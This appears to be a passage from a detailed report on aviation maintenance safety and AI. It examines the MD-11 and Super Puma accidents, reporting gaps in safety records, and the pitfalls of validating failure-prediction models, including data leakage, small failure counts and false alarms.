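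By then, races had failed on five aircraft at 6,058, 8,515, 8,663, 11,172 and 13,650 cycles, according to AVweb's *Guest Post* by Teresa Konopka, a safety engineer who used to work at Boeing. None of these aircraft had reached even the old threshold. At the hearing, Homendy said "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures". An FAA witness replied that the agency relies on the applicant for the supporting data.

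Konopka argues that reviewers hesitated less over the request because the bearing was not classified as a principal structural element. This is hard to reconcile with testimony that the threshold applied to the lugs, which had always had that classification. The "not a safety issue" finding is a more likely influence. The FAA's reviewers rely on the applicant's analysis, which should take service reports into account, and Boeing had closed its only safety case on the bearing after concluding that the lugs would hold.

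The change may have mattered a great deal. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the aircraft that crashed had made about 21,000 cycles. The special inspection would have come due about 1,100 cycles before the accident under the old threshold of 19,900, but was still about 8,000 cycles away under the new one. Nobody has established how large the lug cracks were at 19,900 cycles, so the inspection might have found nothing.

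On the evening of November 4, both lugs broke and the left engine and its pylon tore away just after the pilots raised the nose, when the tension on the cracked lug was highest. The engine swung up and over the fuselage. The aircraft climbed no higher than 29 feet and crashed in an industrial area after 22 seconds in flight. The crash killed 15 people, three crew and 12 on the ground, and injured 23 others (Homendy, 2026, *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*).

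### How Boeing, UPS and the FAA explain it

Boeing accepts that its earlier staff made the wrong decision but cannot explain how they reached it. Scott Hirsch, who directs fleet operations for its commercial aircraft, told the hearing, "I don't understand the decision protocol that they used". He said Boeing would report the same incidents to the FAA today.

David Springer, a senior engineering director at UPS, testified that the airline relies on Boeing to judge whether a problem is safety-critical. UPS's head of quality assurance said the airline would have been more concerned if it had known about the lug damage. This explanation is plausible, but it is also the one that suits UPS best. Boeing had recommended a better bearing in 2008, and UPS could have fitted it without believing that the old one was dangerous. The airline also argued at the hearing that daily inspections would not have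 revealed the bearing failures, according to Z93 Country (2026). Homendy stopped that line of questioning as speculative. Inspections after the crash found displaced races on three of UPS's 26 MD-11s, so careful checks can find at least the advanced cases.

The FAA says it misunderstood how serious a bearing failure could be, and now thinks the bearing should have been classified as a principal structural element. Reports differ on whether Boeing agrees. STAT Times, in an article that draws on the victims' lawyers, reports that Boeing has decided the part belongs in that class. WDRB (2026), a Louisville broadcaster, reported in July that Boeing had not reclassified it. Both could be right if Boeing's engineers accept the new classification but the company has not yet formally adopted it.

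Guzzetti thinks Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance contractor all played some part. The FAA let the MD-11 fly again in May 2026 with new bearings and more frequent inspections, and FedEx has resumed flying it. UPS had already retired its MD-11s.

### Who heard about the failures

Investigators found ten earlier failures of the bearing. Operators told Boeing about seven and the FAA about four. The overlap was small.

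| Who received a report | Failures |
|---|---|
| Boeing only | 5 |
| FAA only | 2 |
| Both | 2 |
| Neither | 1 |

The failure reported to neither was the most recent, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022. By then, a FedEx engineer who looked up the bearing would have found Boeing's statement that its failure did not endanger the flight, and so would have had little reason to report another one. The rules may also have discouraged a report. Manufacturers must report a significant defect in an aircraft's primary structure, which clearly includes a cracked lug, but it is less clear whether that includes a bearing that nobody had classified as principal.

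The label cannot explain all of the gaps in reporting, though. FedEx's August 2007 report, sent before Boeing's board had made its judgment, went to the FAA but apparently not to Boeing. Reporting was already incomplete before the label, and the ten cases are too few to show whether it got worse afterwards.

Boeing submits about 4,000 reports a year through the safety process, according to Brian Knaup, who manages that work at the FAA. About half count as potential safety issues, and between 50 and 100 of those lead to an airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must obey. That is at most one report in 40. Because it has so many to sort, the FAA depends heavily on the manufacturer's first judgement of which ones matter.

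### One wrong analysis

A simpler reading of the case is that the label did not contribute to the crash. Boeing believed that one lug would hold if the other failed. If that had been true, "not a safety issue" would have been accurate, an informational letter would have been the right way to tell airlines, and UPS would have been right to take no action. On this reading, the fault was a single engineering error, and any grading scheme that relied on it would have produced the same grade.

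The order of events supports it. Boeing knew about the bent lug in 2002 and the cracked lug in 2007 before its board reached a verdict, so the verdict could not have hidden them. A strict grade also did not protect the lugs when Boeing asked to postpone their inspection. The third view of support AI, grading each use by its worst effect, would not have helped either, because the board tried to do that and misjudged what a broken bearing would cause.

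But this reading explains why Boeing made the mistake better than it explains why the mistake lasted 18 years. The board had in effect predicted that a broken race would leave the lug joint sound, and Boeing could have tested this prediction against later reports. The reports of 2008 and 2009 again described bent lugs, and Konopka writes that Boeing learned of another deformed lug in 2017. Boeing had this evidence, but once the case was labeled "not a safety issue", nobody had a duty to reopen it, and the next operator to read Boeing's letter learned nothing about the lugs.

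The wrong analysis therefore seems to have come first and done more harm, while the label kept people from correcting it. A small change to the procedure could have helped, whatever grade the case received. When a board closes a case, it could write down which finding would prove its decision wrong, such as any further damage to a lug, and have that finding reopen the case automatically.

### A door plug with no removal record

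The failure behind Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 came at an earlier step, when nobody created a record. AI had no part in this accident either. Minutes after a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 left Portland, Oregon, on January 5, 2024, its door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out. Several people had minor injuries and nobody died.

Four bolts that should have kept the plug from sliding out of place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a contractor could repair rivets next to it. Boeing's procedure called for a record whenever workers removed such a part, and that record would have prompted an inspection after they put it back. No one made the record, so no one inspected the bolts. The NTSB concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not given its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight to follow the procedure consistently.

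Nobody had judged the plug unimportant, and the check on it was strict, but the check depended on paperwork that people could forget. The finished file looked complete, so software that plans inspections from such files would have found nothing to schedule. For the MD-11 bearing, the records existed, but the "no safety issue" label made them look harmless.

### What a model would learn from these records

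We can infer that a developer training a model on the MD-11 records before the crash would have had records of four of the ten failures from the FAA's reports alone, or seven from Boeing's files alone, some of them incomplete. With both sources, the developer would have had nine.

The labels are a bigger problem than the missing cases. Suppose the developer trained a model on safety staff's past judgements to sort new reports by how dangerous they are. AVweb reports that Boeing formally reviewed only two of the earlier bearing reports and found no safety issue in either. Both reviews would have taught the model that a broken race is harmless. It would then have given the next broken race a low score, which an engineer could have mistaken for a second opinion, although it only repeated Boeing's 2007 one.

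The grade also affects what mechanics look for. If an airline tells its mechanics to check a joint for corrosion, the records will show no findings for a joint whose race has cracked but not moved. A model that uses those records will miss the crack, just as it misses dents that inspectors overlook.

A model can also make uneven reporting worse. Suppose two parts each develop 100 faults a year, but mechanics report 90 for the part with the high grade and only 30 for the part with the low one. A model trained on those reports will estimate that the first part fails three times as often. If planners then halve inspections of the second part and its reports fall to 15, the next version of the model will estimate that the first part fails six times as often, even though the real rates have not changed. These figures are invented, but the gap can widen this way simply because people follow the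 model's advice.

AI might also have helped in this case. Witnesses at the hearing described inconsistent part names and codes in the FAA's database, which make trends hard to search for. A language model can match differently worded reports about the same bearing, and one given all the mechanics' descriptions might have revealed how often a damaged lug appeared beside a broken race. It would have needed both organisations' reports and the mechanics' original words, with Boeing's verdict stored separately as an opinion. If developers keep only the verdict because a short label is easier to train on, they discard the details that could have shown it was wrong. Testing the model on other records from the same files would not expose this loss, because those records would lack the same details.

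## How well failure predictions can be validated

Before an airline lets a model take over an inspection, someone has to estimate how often the model will miss a fault. The usual method is to hold back some records during training, run the model on them and count the mistakes. This works if the held-back records resemble the data the model will process in service, and if enough of them end in failure. Published research on failure prediction often meets neither condition.

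### Building and testing a RUL model

Records of real failures are scarce because airlines try to replace parts before they fail, so many researchers use simulated ones. NASA has published data on simulated engines wearing out, which it created with C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), its software for simulating a large jet engine. As Saxena, Goebel and colleagues describe in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, each engine starts with a random amount of wear, and its flow and efficiency then decline exponentially. The simulated fault is a worsening loss of performance, not a particular crack or worn blade.

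Every training engine runs until it fails, so a developer can count back from the failure to find the true remaining useful life (RUL) at any earlier cycle. An engine that failed at cycle 200 had 80 cycles left at cycle 120 and 150 left at cycle 50. Developers commonly cap the RUL at 125 cycles because a healthy engine gives little sign of when it will fail.

In *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) use a fairly typical method. They drop the 7 of 21 sensors whose readings barely change and cut the remaining data into windows of 30 consecutive cycles. They label each window with the remaining useful life (RUL) at its last cycle, then train a neural network to predict the label from the window.

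In NASA's test sets, each engine's records stop some time before it fails. The model predicts how long each engine has left, and the developer compares the predictions with the true figures. Researchers have often skipped this step. *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, by Ramasso and Saxena, covers 40 publications, of which only 11 used the full training and test sets. Others tested on part of the training data, or sorted engines into stages of wear instead of predicting their remaining life. More than half used the simplest of the five sets, which has one kind of fault and one operating condition.

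A newer version, N-CMAPSS, simulates the engines under realistic flight conditions. A good result on it shows that a method can learn the patterns NASA programmed, but a real engine may fail in ways the simulation leaves out.

### What counts as a good prediction

The best-known score for these predictions comes from NASA's 2008 *Prognostics Data Challenge*. The error d is the predicted remaining useful life (RUL) minus the true RUL, so d is negative when the model predicted failure too early and positive when it predicted failure too late. Each engine adds exp(−d/13) − 1 to the total for an early prediction and exp(d/10) − 1 for a late one. Lower totals are better, and perfect predictions score zero.

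| True RUL (cycles) | Predicted RUL | Error d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 early | 3.7 |
| 100 | 120 | 20 late | 6.4 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 late | 6.4 |
| 100 | 165 | 65 late | 664 |

An airline that replaces a part 20 cycles early loses 20 cycles of use. If it schedules the replacement 20 cycles too late, the part may fail in flight. The score penalizes the second error only 1.7 times as heavily as the first. That weighting may suit a contest, but a developer who tunes a model to get the best score accepts it for every part, however serious a failure would be.

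The score also doesn't depend on how much life the part had left. In the table, a late prediction for an engine with 100 cycles left adds the same penalty as an equally late one for an engine with 10. The airline has plenty of time to correct the first prediction as new readings arrive, but the second engine will probably fail before anyone expects it to. Because the penalty grows exponentially, one prediction that is 65 cycles late adds more to the total than 100 predictions that are each 20 cycles late.

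In *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, Saxena, Celaya and colleagues proposed measures closer to what a planner needs. One is the prognostic horizon, the time left before failure when the model's prediction first falls within a chosen margin, alpha, of the true end of life. If a part fails at cycle 240 and alpha is 5 percent, or 12 cycles, the prediction must fall between cycles 228 and 252. If the model first makes such a prediction at cycle 180, the horizon is 60 cycles. That is long enough if a replacement takes 40 cycles to arrive, but too short if it takes 80.

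The horizon starts at the first good prediction, even if later ones are worse. Alpha-lambda accuracy is a stricter test because it checks whether the predicted RUL is within a percentage, alpha, of the true RUL at a chosen moment. Lambda sets that moment as a fraction of the time between the first prediction and the failure. If the model makes its first prediction at cycle 140 and the part fails at cycle 240, a lambda of 0.5 means cycle 190, when the part has 50 cycles left. With alpha at 10 percent, the prediction passes if it is between 45 and 55 cycles. The allowed error shrinks as the failure gets closer, so at cycle 230 the prediction has to be between 9 and 11 cycles.

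Both measures can also account for the model's uncertainty. The developer sets a minimum probability, beta, and a prediction passes only if the model puts at least that much probability inside the margin. A model that gives the right answer on average but spreads its estimate over 200 cycles would fail.

Only two of the 40 publications that Ramasso and Saxena reviewed used the horizon or alpha-lambda accuracy. Researchers favoured the contest score, partly because it was the only measure with published results to compare against.

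These measures assume that another program has already detected the fault correctly and triggered the prediction. A model could have an excellent horizon on every fault it is given even if the detector misses one fault in five. When a model replaces an inspection, missed faults matter more than errors in the predicted failure date.

### Test data that the model has already seen

Data leakage is a testing flaw in which information from the test data reaches the model during training and inflates its test score. Developers can easily cause it by accident when they cut sensor readings into overlapping windows. If each 30-cycle window starts one cycle after the previous one, consecutive windows share 29 cycles. If a developer then picks the test set at random from these windows, nearly every test window has a close copy in the training set.

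Tests of a model that detects bearing damage can be misleading if recordings of the same bearing appear in both the training and test data. Researchers train these models on vibration recorded from healthy and damaged bearings on a laboratory rig. Each bearing also has vibration patterns unrelated to damage, so the model can learn to identify a bearing from those patterns and label it damaged. It will then fail on newly installed bearings.

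This flaw is very common in published work. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 40 of 41 studies using the most popular bearing dataset, from Case Western Reserve University, were open to this kind of bias. Another review covered 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that only six split their data rigorously. Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 papers from 2025. Eight had split the data at random, nine had put the same bearings in both the training and test sets under different operating conditions, and one did not explain its split. Thirteen of the 18 reported results above 99 percent.

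When researchers switched to testing on unseen bearings, accuracy fell from near 100 percent to about 40 to 60 percent. The drop alone does not prove leakage, because holding back whole bearings for the test leaves fewer for training, which might make the model worse.

Vieira and colleagues removed this doubt by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test. They used healthy and naturally worn bearings from Paderborn University, each of which had been recorded 20 times under each of four operating conditions. For each of 20 different splits, they trained a network on the first three quarters of 15 of the 20 recordings, using only three of the conditions. They could then test the same network on unseen bearings, or on the condition, recordings or final quarters they had held out. They repeated the experiment with three ways of presenting the vibration data to the network.

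| What the test data had in common with the training data | Vibration over time | Frequencies | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unseen bearings) | 54 | 61 | 77 |
| Same bearings, different operating condition | 87 | 92 | 88 |
| Same bearings and condition, different recording | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Later part of the same recordings | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The figures are AUROC scores in percent, not accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher fault score to a recording with the fault than to one without it, so 50 is no better than guessing. In the first column, the same network goes from almost guessing to almost perfect, though only the test changed.

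Leakage also hides which method is best. The envelope spectrum, which brings out the repeated knocks of a damaged surface, performed much better than the other two methods on unseen bearings, but all three looked equally good on leaked data. In a separate simulation, Vieira and colleagues built a problem in which no method could truly exceed 90.3 percent accuracy. The leaky test gave accuracies above that limit and favoured the worse of two models.

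The effect was smaller for bearings from the University of Ottawa, where the network scored 87 to 90 on unseen bearings and about 100 on later parts of recordings it had trained on. That dataset includes each of 20 bearings in three states of health, so the network had more variety to learn from. Some studies of the Paderborn bearings also report strong results with apparently strict splits, including one with 98.3 percent accuracy. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results, so it is unclear whether the earlier studies used a better method or had an undetected data leak.

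Shamim and colleagues found an even larger gap in July 2026, using vibration data from a NASA test that ran bearings until one failed. When they split overlapping windows of the recording randomly between training and testing, their network identified the stage of wear correctly 99.9 percent of the time. When they first cut the recording into separate blocks and assigned whole blocks to training or testing, accuracy averaged 30 percent, ranging from 20 to 60 percent depending on the random starting point.

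The 30 percent is not a reliable measure of the network's ability either. Nobody had measured the wear, so the researchers assigned each reading a stage based on how far into the test it was taken, and labelled the first 55 percent of the test healthy. A program that labelled every reading healthy would have beaten the network's average. The dataset is probably too small to show whether the method works, and the leaky evaluation had hidden that.

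The block method has a weakness too. The researchers also applied it to C-MAPSS, where accuracy was a steady 84 percent. But the blocks are 150 cycles long and the average engine lasts about 200, so one engine can contribute blocks to both training and testing. No reading appears in both sets, but this is still leakage by the standard Vieira and colleagues set for bearings, and the test does not show how the network would do on an engine it had never seen.

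The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on how the model will be used. If an airline will use it to monitor newly fitted pumps, the test has to use pumps that were not in the training data. If the model will always monitor the same machine, testing it on later data from that machine is reasonable, as long as no test window overlaps the training data.

### How many failures a test needs

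Even with a clean split between training and test data, a test may include too few failures to show that a model's miss rate is low enough. Suppose a model detects all 30 failed parts in a test. If its true miss rate were 10 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4 percent. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. At that confidence level, it cannot rule out a rate of 8 percent, which would be very bad for a model that replaces an inspection of a critical part.

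A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of failures tested.

| Failures tested, with none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is the largest number of direct tests that EASA's helicopter guidance suggests for a catastrophic failure. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent takes about 300 failures with no misses. If the model misses one, the developer needs about 470 failures.

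These have to be 300 different parts. In the Ottawa experiment described above, the test set had up to 240 one-second segments. About 160 of them contained a fault, but they came from only eight bearings. If a model caught all 160 and the developer counted each as a separate case, the miss rate would seem to be at most about 2 percent. But with only eight bearings, it could be as high as 31 percent. This mistake is related to data leakage, since both come from treating many recordings of one part as many parts.

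Collecting 300 cases of a rare fault can take years. If a fault appears once in 10,000 flights, collecting 300 cases takes about 3 million flights, nearly 8 percent of the flights IATA counted worldwide in 2025. If it appears once in a million flights, collecting them takes almost eight years of the world's flights. The parts whose failure would be worst usually fail least often, so the models that predict those failures have the least data for validation.

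### Why most alarms can be false

Rare faults also make false alarms a bigger problem than a test suggests. For example, a model might detect 99 percent of faults and raise a false alarm on 1 percent of healthy flights. If one flight in 10,000 has a fault, then in a million flights the model would detect 99 of the 100 faults and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

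The same model would look very good in a typical laboratory test. In the experiment by Vieira and colleagues, 11 of the 17 Paderborn bearings were damaged. With that proportion of damaged bearings, more than 99 percent of the model's alarms would be correct. Accuracy would not be a useful measure in service either, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99 percent of flights.

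The 1 percent rate is also optimistic compared with the better laboratory results. Vieira and colleagues set their models to catch 90 percent of faults in unseen bearings and measured the false alarm rate. For the Ottawa bearings, it was between 7 and 9 percent for three kinds of damage and 46 percent for a fourth, damage to the cage that holds the balls apart. For the Paderborn bearings, it was 24 percent for inner ring damage and 60 percent for outer ring damage. These rates apply to one-second pieces of vibration, and a real system would combine many of them before alerting anyone, so they don't apply directly to flights.

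Whether one real alarm in 100 is acceptable depends on what checking each alarm involves. If an engineer can dismiss a false alarm by looking at a graph for ten minutes, finding each real fault takes about 17 hours, which is worthwhile if the fault could bring down an aircraft. If every alarm means opening a gearbox, mechanics will disturb about 100 healthy gearboxes for each faulty one they find, and they will reassemble some of them incorrectly.

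A developer can reduce false alarms by alerting only when the model flags two flights in a row. If the errors on the two flights were independent, the false alarm rate would fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and about half of all alarms would be real. But a loose sensor that causes a false alarm on Monday will probably cause another on Tuesday, so the improvement is usually smaller and has to be measured on real flights.

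### Testing with fewer failures

Developers can work around the shortage of failures in several ways. The most direct is to damage parts on purpose, for example by cutting a notch in a gear tooth, and check whether the model detects the damage. They can create as many faults as the budget allows, including small ones that are hard to detect, without waiting for them to occur.

The drawback of seeded faults is that a cut notch may not vibrate like a natural crack. The Paderborn collection includes 12 artificially damaged bearings and 14 that wore out in accelerated life tests. Its creators found that models trained on the artificial damage did poorly on the natural damage, which is why Vieira and colleagues left out the artificially damaged bearings. Seeded faults can reveal a model's weaknesses, such as missing a deep notch, more reliably than they can show that it will detect a real crack.

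Another way is to use the physics of the damage. If engineers know how fast a crack grows under each load, they can predict a part's remaining life without seeing hundreds of similar parts fail, and they can check the growth law on small metal samples in a laboratory. Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics*, note that physics-based models are hard to validate, depend on assumptions about operating conditions and usually cover single components instead of whole systems. Hybrid models combine the physics with sensor data and need less training data than purely statistical ones. Physical analysis can also start from a wrong assumption, as Boeing's did for the MD-11's engine mount, though that case did not involve AI.

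A model can predict a range of cycles until failure, such as 40 to 90 with 90 percent probability, instead of a single number such as 60. A cautious planner can then work from the lower end. Salinas-Camus and colleagues consider this information about uncertainty crucial for planning maintenance, but found that a significant share of the machine-learning studies they reviewed did not report any.

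A predicted range for a part's life is useful only if it contains the true life as often as claimed, and checking that requires observed failures. A model's 90 percent ranges should contain the true life of about 27 parts in 30. But a model whose ranges are too narrow, and contain the true life only 80 percent of the time, would still get 27 or more out of 30 about one time in eight. An uncertainty estimate can make a model safer to use, but it doesn't replace evidence that the model works.

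Failure predictions are much easier to validate for parts whose wear mechanics can measure directly. When an airline replaces a brake, it can measure the remaining thickness and compare it with the prediction, so every replacement tests the prediction even if the brake hasn't failed. Such measurements are harder to get for a crack deep inside a part, or for an electronic unit that works normally until it stops.

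### Learning from aircraft in service

An airline's own fleet is the natural place to collect better evidence, but predictions are hard to test there. If the airline replaces a part that the model predicts will fail, nobody learns whether the part would have failed, but leaving it in place to find out risks the failure. Saxena and colleagues call this the paradox of prognostics.

As the aviation professionals who met in Brussels suggested, an airline can avoid the paradox by introducing the model in stages, at first running it alongside the usual inspections and comparing the results. This tests the model on the airline's own aircraft, sensors and faults, which no public dataset can do.

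The comparison can still understate the model's miss rate, because inspectors miss faults too. Suppose that out of 1,000 faults the inspectors miss 100 and the model misses 50, including 30 that are so hard to see that both miss them. The inspectors report 900 faults, and the model misses 20 of those. Its miss rate appears to be 2.2 percent instead of 5 percent because the comparison leaves out the 30 faults that neither finds.

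To find faults that both the inspectors and the model missed, the airline would have to take apart some of the parts that both had cleared. That is expensive when nearly all of those parts are sound. It makes most sense when a part is coming off the aircraft anyway, for an overhaul or at the end of its permitted life, and a workshop can open it without adding risk.

Published results from real-world use do not give a miss rate, because neither Boeing's figures for its alert service nor the American railway tests include the faults that everyone missed.

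A trial in service also has to continue for as long as the model keeps changing. The airline can rerun each new version on the stored records, but the developer may have used those records to retrain it, which brings back the problem of leakage. Withholding a set of failures from the developer would prevent this, but would leave some of the scarcest data out of training.

### Better benchmarks

Researchers have started to make offline tests harder to get wrong. Telyatnikov, Theiler and colleagues (2026) present software in *Picid* that fixes the rules for splitting the data, preparing it and scoring the predictions, so that every model is tested the same way. They had audited 329 papers from 2022 to 2025 and found public code for only eight, so anyone checking the others would have to guess many of these rules.

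In a comparison of 13 models on 12 datasets covering batteries, bearings, jet engines and other equipment, no model was best on every dataset. On one of the N-CMAPSS engine sets, a simple exponential curve had a normalised error of 5.35, against 4.89 for the best of the 13. On a second set from the same simulator, the curve did much worse, with an error of 10.96 against 6.85. Several transformer models, the kind of network behind language models, predicted remaining life well on some sets but performed close to chance on most tasks that involved identifying a fault.

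Small choices outside the model can change how accurate failure predictions appear. In *Auditing Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS Remaining Useful Life Evaluation*, Gupta (2026) ran 1,080 experiments that varied both the model and the preparation of the data. Sensor readings depend on altitude and speed, so a developer can rescale them all together or separately for each operating condition. On the two C-MAPSS datasets with several conditions, rescaling them separately lowered the error in predicted remaining life in every matched comparison, by an average of 4.4 cycles on one dataset and 7.4 on the other. A researcher who prepared the data this way for a new model, but not for the old one, could report a large improvement that came entirely from the preparation.

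*Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, by Jachymczyk and Lalik, defines six fixed tests using the Case Western and Paderborn bearings. Some were so easy that models could hardly improve on them, while others remained difficult, a difference that an average over all six would hide. The paper's rule keeps each recording entirely in either the training or the test data, but it allows recordings of the same bearing in both. A test is therefore stricter if it also uses different bearings for training and testing.

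A good benchmark makes it possible to reject a weak model with little effort and compare two strong ones fairly, but it cannot show that the better one is safe for a particular fleet. Telyatnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their software does not fix wrong labels or inconsistent definitions of failure, and does not yet test uncertainty estimates or models that keep learning after release. A maintenance organisation would still have to test the chosen model on its own equipment.

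### Tests for language models

TabPFN and TabDPT, the two best models on average in the *Picid* comparison, are foundation models for tables and were not designed for machinery. Developers train them in advance on many different problems, and they can then make predictions from examples in a new dataset, much as a language model follows examples in a prompt. This could help where failures are scarce, since the model needs less training on the equipment itself, but it does not reduce the number of failures needed to test the model.

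Language models that search manuals or read repair records need a different kind of test because their output is text, but leakage is, if anything, harder to rule out. NASA has published the true remaining lives for four of the five C-MAPSS sets, and a language model trained on text from the internet may have seen them, along with papers that discuss them. It may also have seen the answers to any other maintenance questions that are answered online. NASA kept the true figures for its contest data hidden, and contestants could upload predictions for the test set only once a day and for the final validation set only once. A tester could likewise write new questions for a language model from the operator's current manuals and never publish the answers.

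The sample-size limit also applies to manual-search tools. If a tool answers 300 test questions correctly, that supports an error rate below about 1 percent for similar questions. But if only 15 of the 300 concern engine mounts or flight controls, the error rate on such questions could still be as high as 18 percent. An operator worried about the dangerous questions should therefore devote most of the test to them, even though mechanics ask them less often. Ten wordings of a question about one bolt still test only one fact, just as 30 recordings of one bearing test only one bearing.

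The test should also include questions that the manual does not answer, or that have different answers for different versions of the aircraft. If a mechanic asks for a torque that is missing from the manual, the tool needs to report that it is missing. A tool that supplies a plausible number instead could score perfectly on a test in which every question had an answer.

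## Whether human and technical checks catch missed faults

The case for lighter oversight depends on a mechanic, a sensor or a second inspector catching what the software misses. Such checks can fail, as they did in two helicopter crashes and a train derailment. The monitoring equipment in those accidents compared measurements with fixed limits or caught metal particles on magnets, and none of it used a modern learned model.

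### G-REDL and the metal particle

On April 1, 2009, the Super Puma helicopter G-REDL was taking oil workers from a North Sea platform to Aberdeen, Scotland, when its main gearbox broke up. The rotor came off about 20 seconds after the crew's first warning, and all 16 people on board died. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) traced the failure to a fatigue crack in one of eight planet gears. These gears circle a central gear in the epicyclic module, which slows the engines' rotation to the speed of the rotor.

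The helicopter's health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) had 18 vibration sensors, but a single sensor covered most of the module. A planet gear turns on a bearing, and the crack probably started in that bearing's outer surface. Bearings vibrate weakly, and the signal fades quickly with distance. Of the module's 98 vibration measures, 18 had alarm thresholds, and none of those concerned a bearing. Wrong gear ratios in the software had also made some of the bearing measures invalid. The records up to the accident contained no unusual trend for the module.

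After the crash, investigators asked GE Aviation to analyse the same data with a newer method, which builds a model of normal vibration from a whole fleet's records and flags departures from it. Of the methods used in these accidents, it is the closest to a learned model. It had outperformed ordinary thresholds in two trials, but it found nothing wrong with G-REDL's gear because the fault had left no trace in the measurements.

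The gearbox also had chip detectors, which are magnetic plugs that attract steel particles from the oil. A particle long enough to bridge a gap of about 2.3 mm completes a circuit, and HUMS records a warning. On March 24, eight days before the accident, HUMS recorded 667 warnings from the detector in the epicyclic module.

Nobody saw the alerts from the helicopter's health and usage monitoring system (HUMS). HUMS stores its data on a card that holds about ten hours, and the rotors had run for longer than that. The card had probably filled up, so the system did not close the record properly, and the ground computer displays no alerts when that happens. The operator, Bond Offshore Helicopters, knew that cards sometimes failed to close but not that this hid the alerts.

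The alerts did appear on March 25, but by the time staff had downloaded the card, the helicopter had left on its next flights. Engineers took the helicopter out of service when it returned. They found nothing when they first inspected the detector. Another download showed 94 more warnings, and an engineer who checked the detector again found a particle 2.88 mm long. Investigators never established why there were so many warnings.

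The engineers planned to replace the gearbox because of the particle. They also had an innocent explanation for it, because they had changed the rotor head on March 1 and that job often leaves metal in the oil. HUMS also showed an odd vibration trend on a different gear, so the engineers telephoned the manufacturer, Eurocopter. The manufacturer later concluded that a flaw in the ground software had caused the trend, so a false alarm had made a simple finding look like a complicated problem.

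Bond's engineer said that during the calls he had told Eurocopter's specialist about the particle in the epicyclic module, but the specialist had understood that several particles had come from the main module below it. They did not use the standard form for such queries, which would have left a written record. Eurocopter then emailed to recommend a task card for identifying particles, and wrote that the helicopter could fly the next morning if the checks found nothing abnormal.

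The maintenance manual also required staff who found a particle on that detector to remove the epicyclic module and collect any others from a ring of magnets inside. Eurocopter assumed that Bond had already done this, and Bond's engineers assumed that the email listed everything they needed to do, so nobody opened the module.

The task card described kinds of particle in words, without pictures. The engineers decided that their particle was silver or cadmium plating, which the card listed as "unimportant", but it was steel from the gear that later broke. Bond cancelled the gearbox replacement but had staff inspect the detectors at every turnaround in Aberdeen. They found nothing more in the remaining 31 flying hours. About three minutes before the gearbox lost its oil pressure, the detector began recording warnings again, but this model of helicopter did not display them to the pilots.

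Cost doesn't seem to explain the decision. Operators leased these gearboxes at a fixed charge per flying hour, so replacing one early cost little extra. Bond's staff also grounded the helicopter and asked for advice, so they did not trust the software blindly. Jarvis and Sleight thought opening the module might have revealed more particles, but could not be sure.

### LN-OJF and the detectors that found nothing

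After the G-REDL crash, Eurocopter removed the ring of magnets, which had kept metal from reaching the other detectors, and European regulators made the change compulsory. Staff also got better instructions for identifying metal particles. These changes dealt with what had gone wrong in Aberdeen, but they depended on a failing gear shedding enough metal for somebody to find.

On April 29, 2016, the rotor came off a similar helicopter, LN-OJF, near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018), a planet gear had again broken from fatigue. The crack had started at a tiny pit in the bearing surface and grown beneath the surface, so little metal came off.

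The mechanics had followed the rules. In the 260 flying hours since the gearbox was installed, they had inspected its chip detectors six times, most recently about 15 hours before the crash, and found no particles. They had also checked the oil filter once. HUMS recorded no abnormal vibration, and investigators concluded that the system, as designed, could not detect this kind of fracture.

Before the final break-up, the gear had shed about 28 square millimetres of metal. A test that the manufacturer, by then called Airbus Helicopters, had started after G-REDL showed that the detectors caught only 12 percent of particles from the epicyclic module. At that rate, they would have caught about 3 square millimetres. The rules required mechanics to remove the gearbox for investigation when the collected particles totalled 50 square millimetres, or when they found one particle above a certain size.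 A gear would have to shed more than 400 square millimetres to reach that total at a 12 percent capture rate.

Airbus Helicopters did not analyse the test results until 2016, partly because other problems had delayed the test. The test rig also lacked the standard oil cooler. Investigators later found that the cooler trapped the largest particles before they reached the filter, so the filter inspection was also less effective than previously thought. European rules required gearboxes to have chip detectors but did not specify how well the detectors had to work.

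A new magnetic plug raises the capture rate for metal particles to 50 percent, which would have caught about 14 of the 28 square millimetres shed by LN-OJF. Airbus Helicopters has also lowered the limits at which mechanics must act. The company estimates that the combined measures would detect damage to a planet gear's outer bearing surface before failure more than 95 percent of the time. The Accident Investigation Board Norway agreed that they reduce the risk but warned that they could still miss a gear that sheds too little metal before it fails. It also called human identification of particles a weak link, because staff had misjudged particles before the G-REDL crash and before a similar crash in Brunei in 1980.

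### Faults that the checks did catch

The same methods have often worked. In 2004, metal particles led mechanics to remove the epicyclic module that was later fitted to G-REDL. Workshop staff replaced all its planet gears, including the one in the position where a newer gear later developed the fatal crack.

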